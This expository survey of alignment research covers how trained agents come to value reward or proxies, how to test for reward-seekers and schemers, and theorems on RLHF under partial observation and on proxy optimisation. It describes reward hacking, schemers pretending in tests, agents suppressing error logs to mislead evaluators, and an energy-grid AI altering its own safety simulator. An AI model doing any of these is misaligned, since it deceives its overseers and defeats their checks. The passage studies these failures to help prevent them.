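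Fixed habits are not enough in a complicated environment, so training also builds a planner. Given desired values for one or more nodes in the world model, the planner finds actions that would bring them about. Ruthenis gives several reasons why training might not set the planner to maximise reward. Reward may be missing from the world model, as genes were from the world models of Stone Age people. If it is present, a planner that overrode the agent's habits to pursue it would lose the know-how in those habits, which the world model does not contain. Making reward the planner's goal could also take many changes, and greedy training would not make them if the early ones brought no benefit.

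Instead, the planner learns to make use of the habits by working out what they are for. It can watch when each habit becomes active, or imagine situations and see what the habit would do. Suppose washing up raises the chance of a tidy kitchen from 0.05 to 0.95, and the owner smiles with probability 0.74 in a tidy kitchen and 0.34 in an untidy one. The chance of a smile is then:

- without washing up, 0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.34 = 0.36
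- with washing up, 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.72

Washing up raises the chance of a tidy kitchen by 0.90, but the chance of a smile, and so of reward, by only 0.36. The planner can also imagine that the owner is away, and the habit still responds to dirty dishes. If it imagines an unsmiling owner in a tidy kitchen, the habit does nothing. The planner concludes that the habit is for keeping the kitchen tidy, and a tidy kitchen becomes one of its goals.

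This goal could diverge from the owner's happiness once the assistant has more options. Locking the owner out of the kitchen would keep it tidier than washing up did, but the owner would be less happy and would smile less. An assistant that valued smiles would have no reason to lock the owner out.

At first the habits control the planner by giving it problems to solve, steering it away from certain plans or overriding its decisions, much as pain, fear and the startle reflex do in people. As the planner becomes more capable, it takes over and combines the goals it has recovered. Ruthenis expects it to move towards a single overall objective, because an agent that alternates between goals keeps undoing its own work, and because consulting a long list of habits is slow.

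The agent may eventually learn about the reward nodes, and training might then lead it to value reward instead of the tidy kitchen. An earlier sketch of this kind of model, from the discussion of Turner's question, suggests that an old habit can persist if it already captures over 90% of the available reward, because a new habit can add little. A new habit that earned ten times as much would replace the old one, but one that earned 1.1 times as much might not.

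How long an old habit lasts depends on the training rule. In a simple policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, the average push towards an action is

(chance of choosing the action) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose an assistant can either help, which earns a reward of 0.74, or ask for a smile, which earns 0.95. If it asks half the time, its average reward is 0.845, and the push towards asking is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.845), or about 0.05. If it asks only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.002, or 25 times weaker. Asking becomes more frequent in both cases, so under this rule the habit of helping survives only if the assistant never tries asking or if training ends soon enough.

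The same sketch predicts that Turner's robot would be unlikely to come to value smiles, because a smile is only one step away from the button press. It would more likely come to value something further back in the chain of causes, which might be very strange. All of this assumes that the agent forms habits first, then a planner, and later learns what determines its reward. An agent that starts with a good understanding of reward may develop differently.

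### When a critic learns the evaluator's mistakes

Some designs include a *critic*, a component that learns to predict reward. In a chatbot, for example, one component might propose a reply and another predict how the user will respond, reasoning about whether the reply is correct and what the user will think of it. The critic scores the reply based on this reasoning, and if the score is low, the chatbot looks for a better reply. People rate how helpful, harmless and honest the replies are, and training adjusts the critic to predict their ratings. The chatbot's learned value is, in effect, whatever the critic has learned to score highly.

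Early in training, the critic might look for signs that the user will say "great" or "amazing". Later it might learn to value honesty. Users often object to errors, so the chatbot already compares its replies with what it believes to be true. The critic can learn that a mismatch tends to mean a low rating.

But the chatbot also has beliefs about what the user believes, and whether a reply conflicts with those beliefs predicts its rating even better. The two rules, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes", give different predictions only when the evaluator is wrong. Then a false reply can earn a high rating and a true one a low rating, so each mistake weakens the first rule and strengthens the second. Since the rules are about equally complex, the critic may never learn the honest one.

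The outcome depends on how well the chatbot understands its evaluators. Suppose it always knows the truth, and a reply gets a high rating exactly when the evaluators believe it. Out of 1,000 replies, they misjudge 50. A critic that predicts ratings from whether a reply is true gets those 50 wrong, while one that predicts them from what the evaluators believe errs only when the chatbot misreads the evaluators. If it misreads them 80 times, truth predicts ratings better, but if it later improves and misreads them only 20 times, their beliefs do. The chatbot could therefore become less honest by understanding people better, even if the evaluators are no less accurate than before. If more careful checking cut the evaluators' mistakes to 10, truth would again predict ratings better.

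Arbital's plastic strawberries example raised a similar problem, but there a preference for simple concepts could favor the intended one. That preference helps little here, because the chatbot already represents both what is true and what people believe. Helpfulness may be even harder to learn. If it means doing what people would want knowing all the consequences, it is a more complicated concept than whether they will like a reply, and it predicts their ratings less well.

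This critic starts with no human-like preferences. Language models usually have no separate critic that chooses their replies, and they learn from a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore start reinforcement learning with a tendency to be honest, which this critic would have to learn from scratch.

### Knowing what people mean and caring about it

*Pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict text, gives it concepts such as honesty and happiness. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen tendencies that use these concepts without having to create the concepts themselves. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that the motives developers intend may have an advantage if developers describe them to the model. It also says that many current models probably finish training without discovering ways to cheat that would have earned more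 reward, so they still behave much as they did after pretraining. Some developers now have a model judge replies against written criteria, which can express much more than a choice between two outputs.

Pretraining also teaches a model about reward. In the discussion of Turner's question, one commenter pointed out that GPT-3, an early language model, could already explain that pressing the reward button brings more reward than doing what people want. Turner replied that this fact is part of the model's world model but does not motivate the model. He also knew about his own brain's reward centre, but did not mainly care about it.

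The commenter then described how the fact could become a motive. A language model in Turner's robot might recognise from its training text that it is in a "make humans smile" experiment. It would continue the story as it predicts such stories go, making the robot reach for the button. The reward that follows would strengthen whatever led to the action. This could happen even if the model did not care about reward beforehand, as long as it acts on the idea at least once.

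It also changes the order of events in Ruthenis's model, because reward is in the world model before training has formed any habits. This removes one of the reasons to expect a nearer cause to become the goal instead of reward, though it does not make reward the goal.

A model can also know a concept that developers want it to use without caring about it. Nate Soares, who also writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes two systems that tell jokes, buy flowers and listen sympathetically during training. The first cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks each person in a well-defended cell and gives them opiates. The second never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other goals, such as obtaining energy and memory, that happened to make people happy during training. When it has more options,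 it mostly pursues those goals and uses few of its resources to make anyone happy.

Soares argues that the two systems need different remedies. Developers have to make the first system's concept of happiness match their own, even in situations they cannot test, whereas they have to get the second system to care about one concept to begin with. If Wentworth is right about compact values, a trained system is more likely to resemble the first. The collection of tendencies Turner describes is closer to the second.

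Soares notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people does not count as making them happy. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, as in Wentworth's example of the fusion generator. This may be because training corrects false beliefs more readily than wrong goals. A false belief about happiness will make some of the system's predictions fail, which allows training to correct it. But if the system understands happiness and pursues something else, its predictions may all be right. Only the reward signal can then correct its goal, and only in situations where the difference affects reward.

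For the same reason, Soares dislikes the term *goal misgeneralisation*, which researchers use when a system pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The term suggests that the system learned the right goal and extended it badly. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but they had no concept of genetic fitness, so they never pursued it. People who use contraception have therefore not misunderstood that goal.

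Soares adds that a system could have both problems, or it might want something else entirely and behave well only because it expects people to shut it down otherwise.

### Observations that would separate the theories

*The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of agent that could all earn the maximum reward in training. A *reward-seeker* wants reward for its own sake. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and earns reward so that training will preserve its influence. A *kludge* has a collection of proxies that together produce the right behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also says that the best-adapted agents of every kind behave alike.

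To tell them apart, an experimenter has to separate things that always occurred together in training. The table shows what household assistants with different learned values might do in three new situations. The original program rewards smiles, and the assistants get no further training.

| New situation | Many tendencies | Values smiles | Values happiness | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant learns that the program now rewards frowns | Carries on as before | Makes the owner smile | Makes the owner happy | Makes the owner frown |
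| A new device can hold a face in a smile | Probably ignores it | Uses it | Leaves it alone | Uses it |
| The owner wears a mask that hides smiles from the camera | Carries on if the usual cues are present | Still causes smiles | Still makes the owner happy | Removes the mask |

An assistant that had come to value a tidy kitchen, as in Ruthenis's model, would go on tidying in all three situations, so these tests alone might not distinguish it from an assistant with many tendencies. An experimenter could tell them apart by offering a new way to keep the kitchen tidy, such as locking the owner out. Only the assistant that values a tidy kitchen should see a reason to use it, because the other has only habits.

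Turner's view is harder to test than the others because it allows so many outcomes. Jan Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models by the computations that influence their actions in particular contexts. Such descriptions may be useful, but a large enough collection of context-dependent motives could describe any behaviour, as *The behavioral selection model* points out. To be testable, the theory would have to predict an agent's tendencies from its training before anyone observes them. *Shard Theory* names this as the programme's aim.

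The case where the program starts to reward frowns is the clearest test for reward-seeking, because only the assistant's beliefs about reward have changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research, 2026) applies this method to language models, including versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. However, vigji could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

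A schemer could pass such a test by pretending. *The behavioral selection model* describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly promise high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it could lose its influence by accepting. But an agent with the values its developers intended might also refuse, so a refusal is evidence against reward-seeking but doesn't show that the agent is safe.

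Researchers could investigate the dispute about compact goals by training copies of one model on five, fifty or five hundred kinds of task, with the same total amount of practice, and then testing them on unfamiliar tasks. If varied training favours general goals, the copies with more varied training should pursue the same thing more consistently across those tasks. If they act consistently only where a task resembles their training, that would support Turner. *Physics of RL* proposes related experiments that make small changes to language models and measure how well reasoning about reward carries over from one task to another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that researchers can compare explanations like these while the trait is forming.

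## Mathematical results on partial views and on optimising proxies

Researchers can assume that a trained agent maximises its score, which sets aside the dispute over what it values. They can then prove what follows when the person scoring it sees only part of what happens, or when the score omits part of what people care about.

### What the evaluator believes happened

In the version of RLHF that Lang and colleagues analyse, the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only some of it. An episode is a sequence of states, and its *return*, G, is the total reward it would earn from someone who saw all of it. The evaluator sees a sequence of observations instead, such as the lines of a log. They form a belief, B, which gives a probability to each episode that might have produced those observations, and they judge the episode by the return they expect:

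observed return = sum over possible episodes of B(episode, given the observations) × G(episode)

When the evaluator compares two episodes, the chance that they prefer one depends on the gap between the observed returns, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Suppose observations are *deterministic*, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns the observed return, up to a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choices, and the agent learns the policy with the highest average observed return. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the same result.

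The household assistant example shows how the observed return can mislead. Suppose the evaluator wants the owner to be happy, sees only a photo of the owner's face, and believes that the assistant always helps. The evaluator puts the probability that the owner is happy at 0.97 if the photo shows a smile and 0.31 if it doesn't. Helping has an average observed return of 0.80, which matches the true probability that the owner is happy. Asking for a smile has an average observed return of 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.31 = 0.94, but the owner is happy only 30% of the time.

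The evaluator goes wrong by misjudging what the assistant is doing. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment, each policy's average observed return would equal its average true return. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always asks for smiles would put the chance of happiness at 0.30 whatever the photo showed. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since an evaluator rarely knows the policy they are judging.

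### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate an episode's return. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the observed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the observed return falls short of the true return, or zero if it does not. Each policy has an average overestimation error and an average underestimation error, taken over the episodes it produces.

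Lang and colleagues use them to define two ways in which a policy can compare badly with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher average observed return.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower average true return.

Asking for smiles is deceptive inflation relative to helping, because it raises both the average overestimation error, from 0.07 to 0.66, and the observed return. The definition refers only to averages, so an agent can meet it without intending to deceive anyone. For overjustification, Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's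 work would give the adviser a more accurate picture of it, but the added accuracy isn't worth the lost planning time.

Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations. If a truly optimal policy does not have the highest observed return, then any policy that RLHF would select but that is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one.

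The proof is short. In any episode at least one of the two errors is zero, so

overestimation error − underestimation error = observed return − true return

and the same equation holds for a policy's averages. The RLHF policy has a higher observed return than the best policy and a lower true return, so the right-hand side is larger for the RLHF policy. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation makes it deceptive inflation and less underestimation makes it overjustification, because the other half of each definition already holds.

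The theorem classifies failures but does not predict how often they happen. Finding that an evaluator overrates an agent is also not enough to tell whether RLHF has failed. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the evaluator overrates the selected policy but it is still the best one, and others where the evaluator underrates it even though a better policy exists.

### What an installation log shows

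In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also keep error messages out of the log, which is all the evaluator sees. The evaluator counts a hidden failure as 1 worse than an open one.

| After the drivers are in place | What the log shows about CUDA | True return |
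|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | A success message | 11 |
| CUDA fails with normal logging | An error message | −4 |
| CUDA fails with errors suppressed | Nothing | −5 |
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped and that it hid a failure, so they value this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An error message is worth −4, so a hidden failure looks better than an open one. The three policies then compare as follows:

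| Policy after installing the drivers | Average true return | Average observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors, which is deceptive inflation. If the evaluator thought a silent log came from a hidden failure with probability above 5/6, they would value it below an error message, and RLHF would select normal logging instead.

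But suspicion can also cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failed installation values that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging has an average return of −2.5. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the error message shows the evaluator that the agent is not hiding anything.

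When the chance that the installation succeeds is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping. If the installation fails, an agent that suppresses errors produces the same log as one that stops, and if it succeeds, it produces a better log, so the agent that suppresses errors always looks better on average.

Lang and colleagues also show that RLHF can fail even when the evaluator reasons correctly. In another example, two actions lead to results that look identical, but the better action occasionally produces a third result that looks different. If the evaluator prefers the shared appearance, RLHF selects the inferior action because it always produces that appearance. If the evaluator prefers the third result, RLHF selects the action that reliably produces it. No preference between the two appearances leads RLHF to the best action.

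### Training that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs

Ordinary RLHF treats each of the evaluator's choices as a judgement of what happened. Lang and colleagues also tried a *belief-aware* version, which treats each choice as a judgement of what the evaluator thinks happened and looks for rewards that would explain the choices.

They tested both versions of RLHF on the CUDA task and on a similar one, in which the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging for NumPy records only errors, so a log with no errors means either that NumPy installed or that the agent never tried. A verbose option records successes too, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter. They simulated the evaluator and gave the learner the exact probability of each choice for 28 pairs of episodes. The table combines the eight results, one for each version in each of four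 cases.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% installed | Stops | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% installed | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

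In the third case, the evaluator is so trusting that an agent trained with ordinary RLHF gets most of the credit for NumPy without trying to install it. In the fourth, the evaluator gives so little credit for a silent success that the agent accepts a penalty for verbose logging.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs restored the best policy in three of the four cases. In both CUDA cases, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to identify the right rewards. The method failed in one of them, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other to luck. Only the two NumPy results therefore support the method. They test the theory in very small environments, with a simulated evaluator who behaved exactly as the learner assumed.

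### Return functions that no feedback can tell apart

In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Each has a true value of 11, so the log is worth 11. But the log would also be worth 11 if success with errors suppressed were worth 31 and success with normal logging were worth −9. An evaluator with these values would make the same choices. A learner that inferred these values would suppress errors, and no further comparisons could correct it.

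Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the *ambiguity*. To belong to it, a difference between two return functions must meet two conditions:

- Its average under the evaluator's belief is zero for everything the evaluator could observe.
- It is a sum of rewards attached to individual states.

They prove that unlimited feedback from an evaluator whose beliefs are known determines the return function up to a constant and the ambiguity. If zero is the only difference that meets both conditions, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant.

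This happens in the NumPy task. An evaluator who is 90% confident that NumPy installed values a silent log at 5.5. Because NumPy can fail with or without Python in place, the learner can use other logs to work out that stopping after installing Python is worth 1. It can then solve 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *x* = 5.5 and find that a silent success is worth 6. Timing can help similarly, because two hidden states that look identical may lead to different delays before the evaluator next sees something informative.

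The learner can do this only if it knows the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that without ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about those beliefs cause errors in the inferred return that are at most proportional to the mistakes. The errors can still be large if the evaluator's choices barely distinguish two return functions. With ambiguity, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

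The mathematics also assumes a finite number of states and an evaluator with a belief about every possible episode. Nobody forms such beliefs about a large software project, and people's beliefs differ. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features they care about. They leave out agents that directly tell the evaluator what they have done, though such reports would give an agent another way to influence those expectations.

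### Proxies that leave out something people care about

A proxy that omits something that matters can fail even when everyone has a clear view. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

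Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. They leave out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

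Suppose the site starts with 4 of each attribute, for a total of 16, and none of the amounts can fall below zero. The robot first uses spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each, which brings the total to 19.7. To raise them further, it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute.

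Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest level. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of states that resources allow and that reach this level must be bounded, ignoring the lowest possible levels of the attributes. This means that no one can keep lowering one attribute forever and make up for it with others. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this is no longer guaranteed.

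Both theorems assume that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy, but this is not true of everything people value. When the household assistant can only help or ignore its owner, for example, neglecting the owner's happiness would lower the proxy. The theorems fit better once the assistant can also ask for smiles, because asking takes time it could have spent helping.

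### Whether the omitted attributes matter enough

In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that the second theorem's condition is both too weak and too strong. Neth considers a world with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. Utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Optimising the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is worse than a starting point of 3 units of each, but slightly better than a starting point of 2 units of each. The condition holds in both cases, so it does not tell us whether optimisation will leave things worse than they were at the start.

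The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Suppose we rescale utility in this example to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states the person prefers. The robot does the same thing as before, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest level. If this holds, optimising the proxy cannot lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than today's. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today.

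Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, which makes it easier to apply than a condition on numerical utilities. But it assumes most of the conclusion, namely that losing the omitted attribute would be worse than the present state. The first theorem adds that the robot will bring about this loss. The argument is therefore only as convincing as the assumption is for a particular proxy. Neth's example is a department that maximises its number of publications and stops caring whether they are significant. Most academics would agree that no number of insignificant papers could make up for the loss of significant ones. The assumption is less obvious for a proxy that omits only minor benefits.

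All these results concern the long run and do not establish how soon the losses begin. In the example, the website improves before it gets worse.

### How far a correlated proxy can be trusted

For a proxy that has a correlation of *r* with the true reward under a base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on what optimising it achieves:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × *D*)

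Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. *D* measures how far the new policy changes what happens. To calculate it, take each possible situation, square the change in its probability, divide by its probability under the base policy, add up the results and take the square root. (The sum before taking the root is the *chi-squared divergence*.)

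The bound works by limiting how much of the proxy gain can be spurious. Under the base policy, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), so changing the probabilities by *D* can shift its average by at most √(1 − *r*²) × *D*. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Under the household assistant's earlier base policy of helping half the time, the owner is happy 55% of the time and the correlation is about 0.80. If the assistant switches to always helping, smiles rise from 54% to 74% of occasions, a gain of 0.40 standard deviations, and *D* is 0.50. By the bound, the spurious part of the gain is at most 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, so the true gain is at least (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.80, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The owner must therefore be happy at least 61% of the time under the new policy.

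With the weaker sign described earlier, in which happy owners smile half the time and unhappy ones a fifth of the time, the correlation is 0.31. The same change in behaviour raises smiles by 0.16 standard deviations, and a rise of up to 0.48 standard deviations could be spurious.

| Correlation of smiles with happiness | New policy | Guaranteed chance that the owner is happy | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
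| 0.80 | Always help | At least 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.31 | Always help | At least 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | Always ask for a smile | No guarantee | 0.30 |

Helping is equally good in the first two rows, but it is guaranteed to be an improvement only with the stronger correlation. Asking for smiles is not guaranteed to be an improvement even with the stronger correlation, because it changes too much. It increases the share of occasions on which an unhappy owner smiles from 4.5% to 66.5%, which raises *D* to 3.0.

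The calculation of *D* has to include everything the true reward depends on, which is a serious difficulty when the target is hidden. An engineer who compared only the frequency of smiles would get a *D* of 0.82 for asking for smiles, and would wrongly conclude that asking must make owners happier. Records of the assistant's actions would prevent this mistake, because they would show that the base policy never asks for smiles, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does things the base policy never does.

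The same restriction rules out guarantees for new ways of doing good. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which the bound never rises above zero, even though a policy improves both the proxy and the true reward without doing anything new. Designers also need to know the correlation, so they must measure the true reward, or something close to it, on a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

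The bound suggests training an agent to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to *D*. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this method in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the true reward increased as total commuting time fell. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving but left other drivers stuck. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

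| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF for a language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |

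The penalty prevented reward hacking in every environment, though the gain over the base policy was small in the pandemic simulator. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. In the RLHF test, the "true reward" was itself a larger reward model, and optimising it hard enough also led to hacking.

RLHF usually penalises an agent for choosing different actions from the base policy at each step, not for ending up in different situations as a result. For a chatbot giving a single reply, the two penalties measure the same change. They differ in longer tasks such as insulin dosing, where giving slightly less insulin at each step can eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the insulin task, penalising changes in action did not improve on the base policy.

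### How much information a safe objective needs

Without a penalty, an agent may depart from familiar behaviour as far as its abilities allow. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell such an agent to keep it safe. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximises the proxy.

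Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The first is the best result available to a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with a randomly initialised network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. The second is the result of expertly pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's preferences. They expect this result to be far worse.

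They prove that, to keep average performance at or above the threshold *v*, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

Here *q* is the average true reward from expertly pursuing an irrelevant goal, plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, the chance that a capable agent could bring it about is averaged over the possible environments, and *p* is the highest of these averages. The number of bits grows with 1/*p* because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough acceptable outcomes that the agent can probably reach one.

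If *v* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers for an AI that maintains software, where they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. For the expression in brackets to equal one terabyte, *q* would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Their conclusion therefore depends on acceptable outcomes being extraordinarily rare and each being hard to reach.

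The first version of the theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about another. A second version sorts outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* could remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

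This seems less convincing for broad groups. If every outcome where the power stays on and nobody tampers with the safety equipment were equally acceptable, a capable agent could nearly always reach one. With *p* close to 1 and the same *v* and *q*, the minimum would fall to a few bits. The theorem cannot show whether human values divide into a few broad groups or a vast number of small ones.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the sensor limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but the paper argues that there are too many such tricks to list in advance. The theorem applies to a fixed proxy, so it does not cover designers who keep correcting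 the proxy as they watch the agent. It also does not cover a model that stops learning before deployment, because such a model may not be maximising any score.

### Stopping in time

If optimising a proxy helps at first and does harm later, its users could stop before the harm begins. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however tight the limit on the information a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit, optimised to some degree, improves on the policy chosen without any information. The result requires only that the best policies available without any knowledge sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The proof does not give designers a way to find a suitable stopping point.

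Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as the robot optimises it. In Neth's account, the proxy at each stage covers the attributes whose changes affect utility most and least, and the robot holds the others constant while shifting resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. Under the bounded-set condition, it eventually reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each affects utility, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

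Neth suggests a less demanding approach called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, pursue it until they notice things getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They only have to know whether things are getting better or worse, which may be realistic for much public policy. With an AI system, they also have to be able to switch it off.

Even this may not be possible when the target is hidden. When the agent in the CUDA example starts suppressing errors, the average true return falls from 3.5 to 3.0 while the average observed return rises from 3.5 to 4.5, so an evaluator watching the logs for a decline would see no reason to stop.

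## Evidence from people and animals

People are the clearest example of learners that value things they cannot observe. A baby's brain produces reward in response to a few simple signs, such as a sweet taste, warmth and perhaps the sight of a face. Yet adults care about the happiness of friends who live abroad, which no sense organ detects, and some give money to strangers they will never meet. How people get from simple signs to concern for others matters because a machine rewarded for smiles might learn to value only smiles.

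### What genes can specify in advance

Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) against the idea that evolution wired reward directly to particular thoughts, so that the thought of helping a friend feels good from the start. The concept of a friend forms through learning, probably in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and its exact location there is hard to predict. People blind from birth, for example, use parts of the cortex quite differently from sighted people. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, yet they still care about others.

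Turner infers that genes cannot specify a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about their family or death. They can specify one that responds to a pattern of light, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. Similarly, before training an AI to value trees, engineers probably cannot write a program that will find the AI's concept of a tree, because they don't know how the AI will represent it.

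A rough estimate of information content supports the same conclusion. One contributor to the discussion of *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. But a short instruction can sometimes specify something complicated. One critic of Turner imagined a genome that encodes a few pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, connects a circuit to whichever neuron responds to them most.

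Turner at first put the chance that genes reach concepts like these at under 4%, but had raised it to 30% by October 2024 because of *gradient routing*. This method trains a neural network so that particular kinds of learning end up in chosen parts of it. If brains do something similar, concepts might form in more predictable places.

Other readers suggested indirect ways genes could shape values, such as imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows whatever large moving object it sees nearby, nearly always a parent, and later follows only that parent. An innate circuit may therefore need to identify the right thing only roughly and briefly, until a more accurate learned concept takes over. Turner replied that a parent is visible, so imprinting does not show how genes could make people value something they cannot observe. He could not think of a sensory sign that would explain why people care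 so consistently about punishing cheats.

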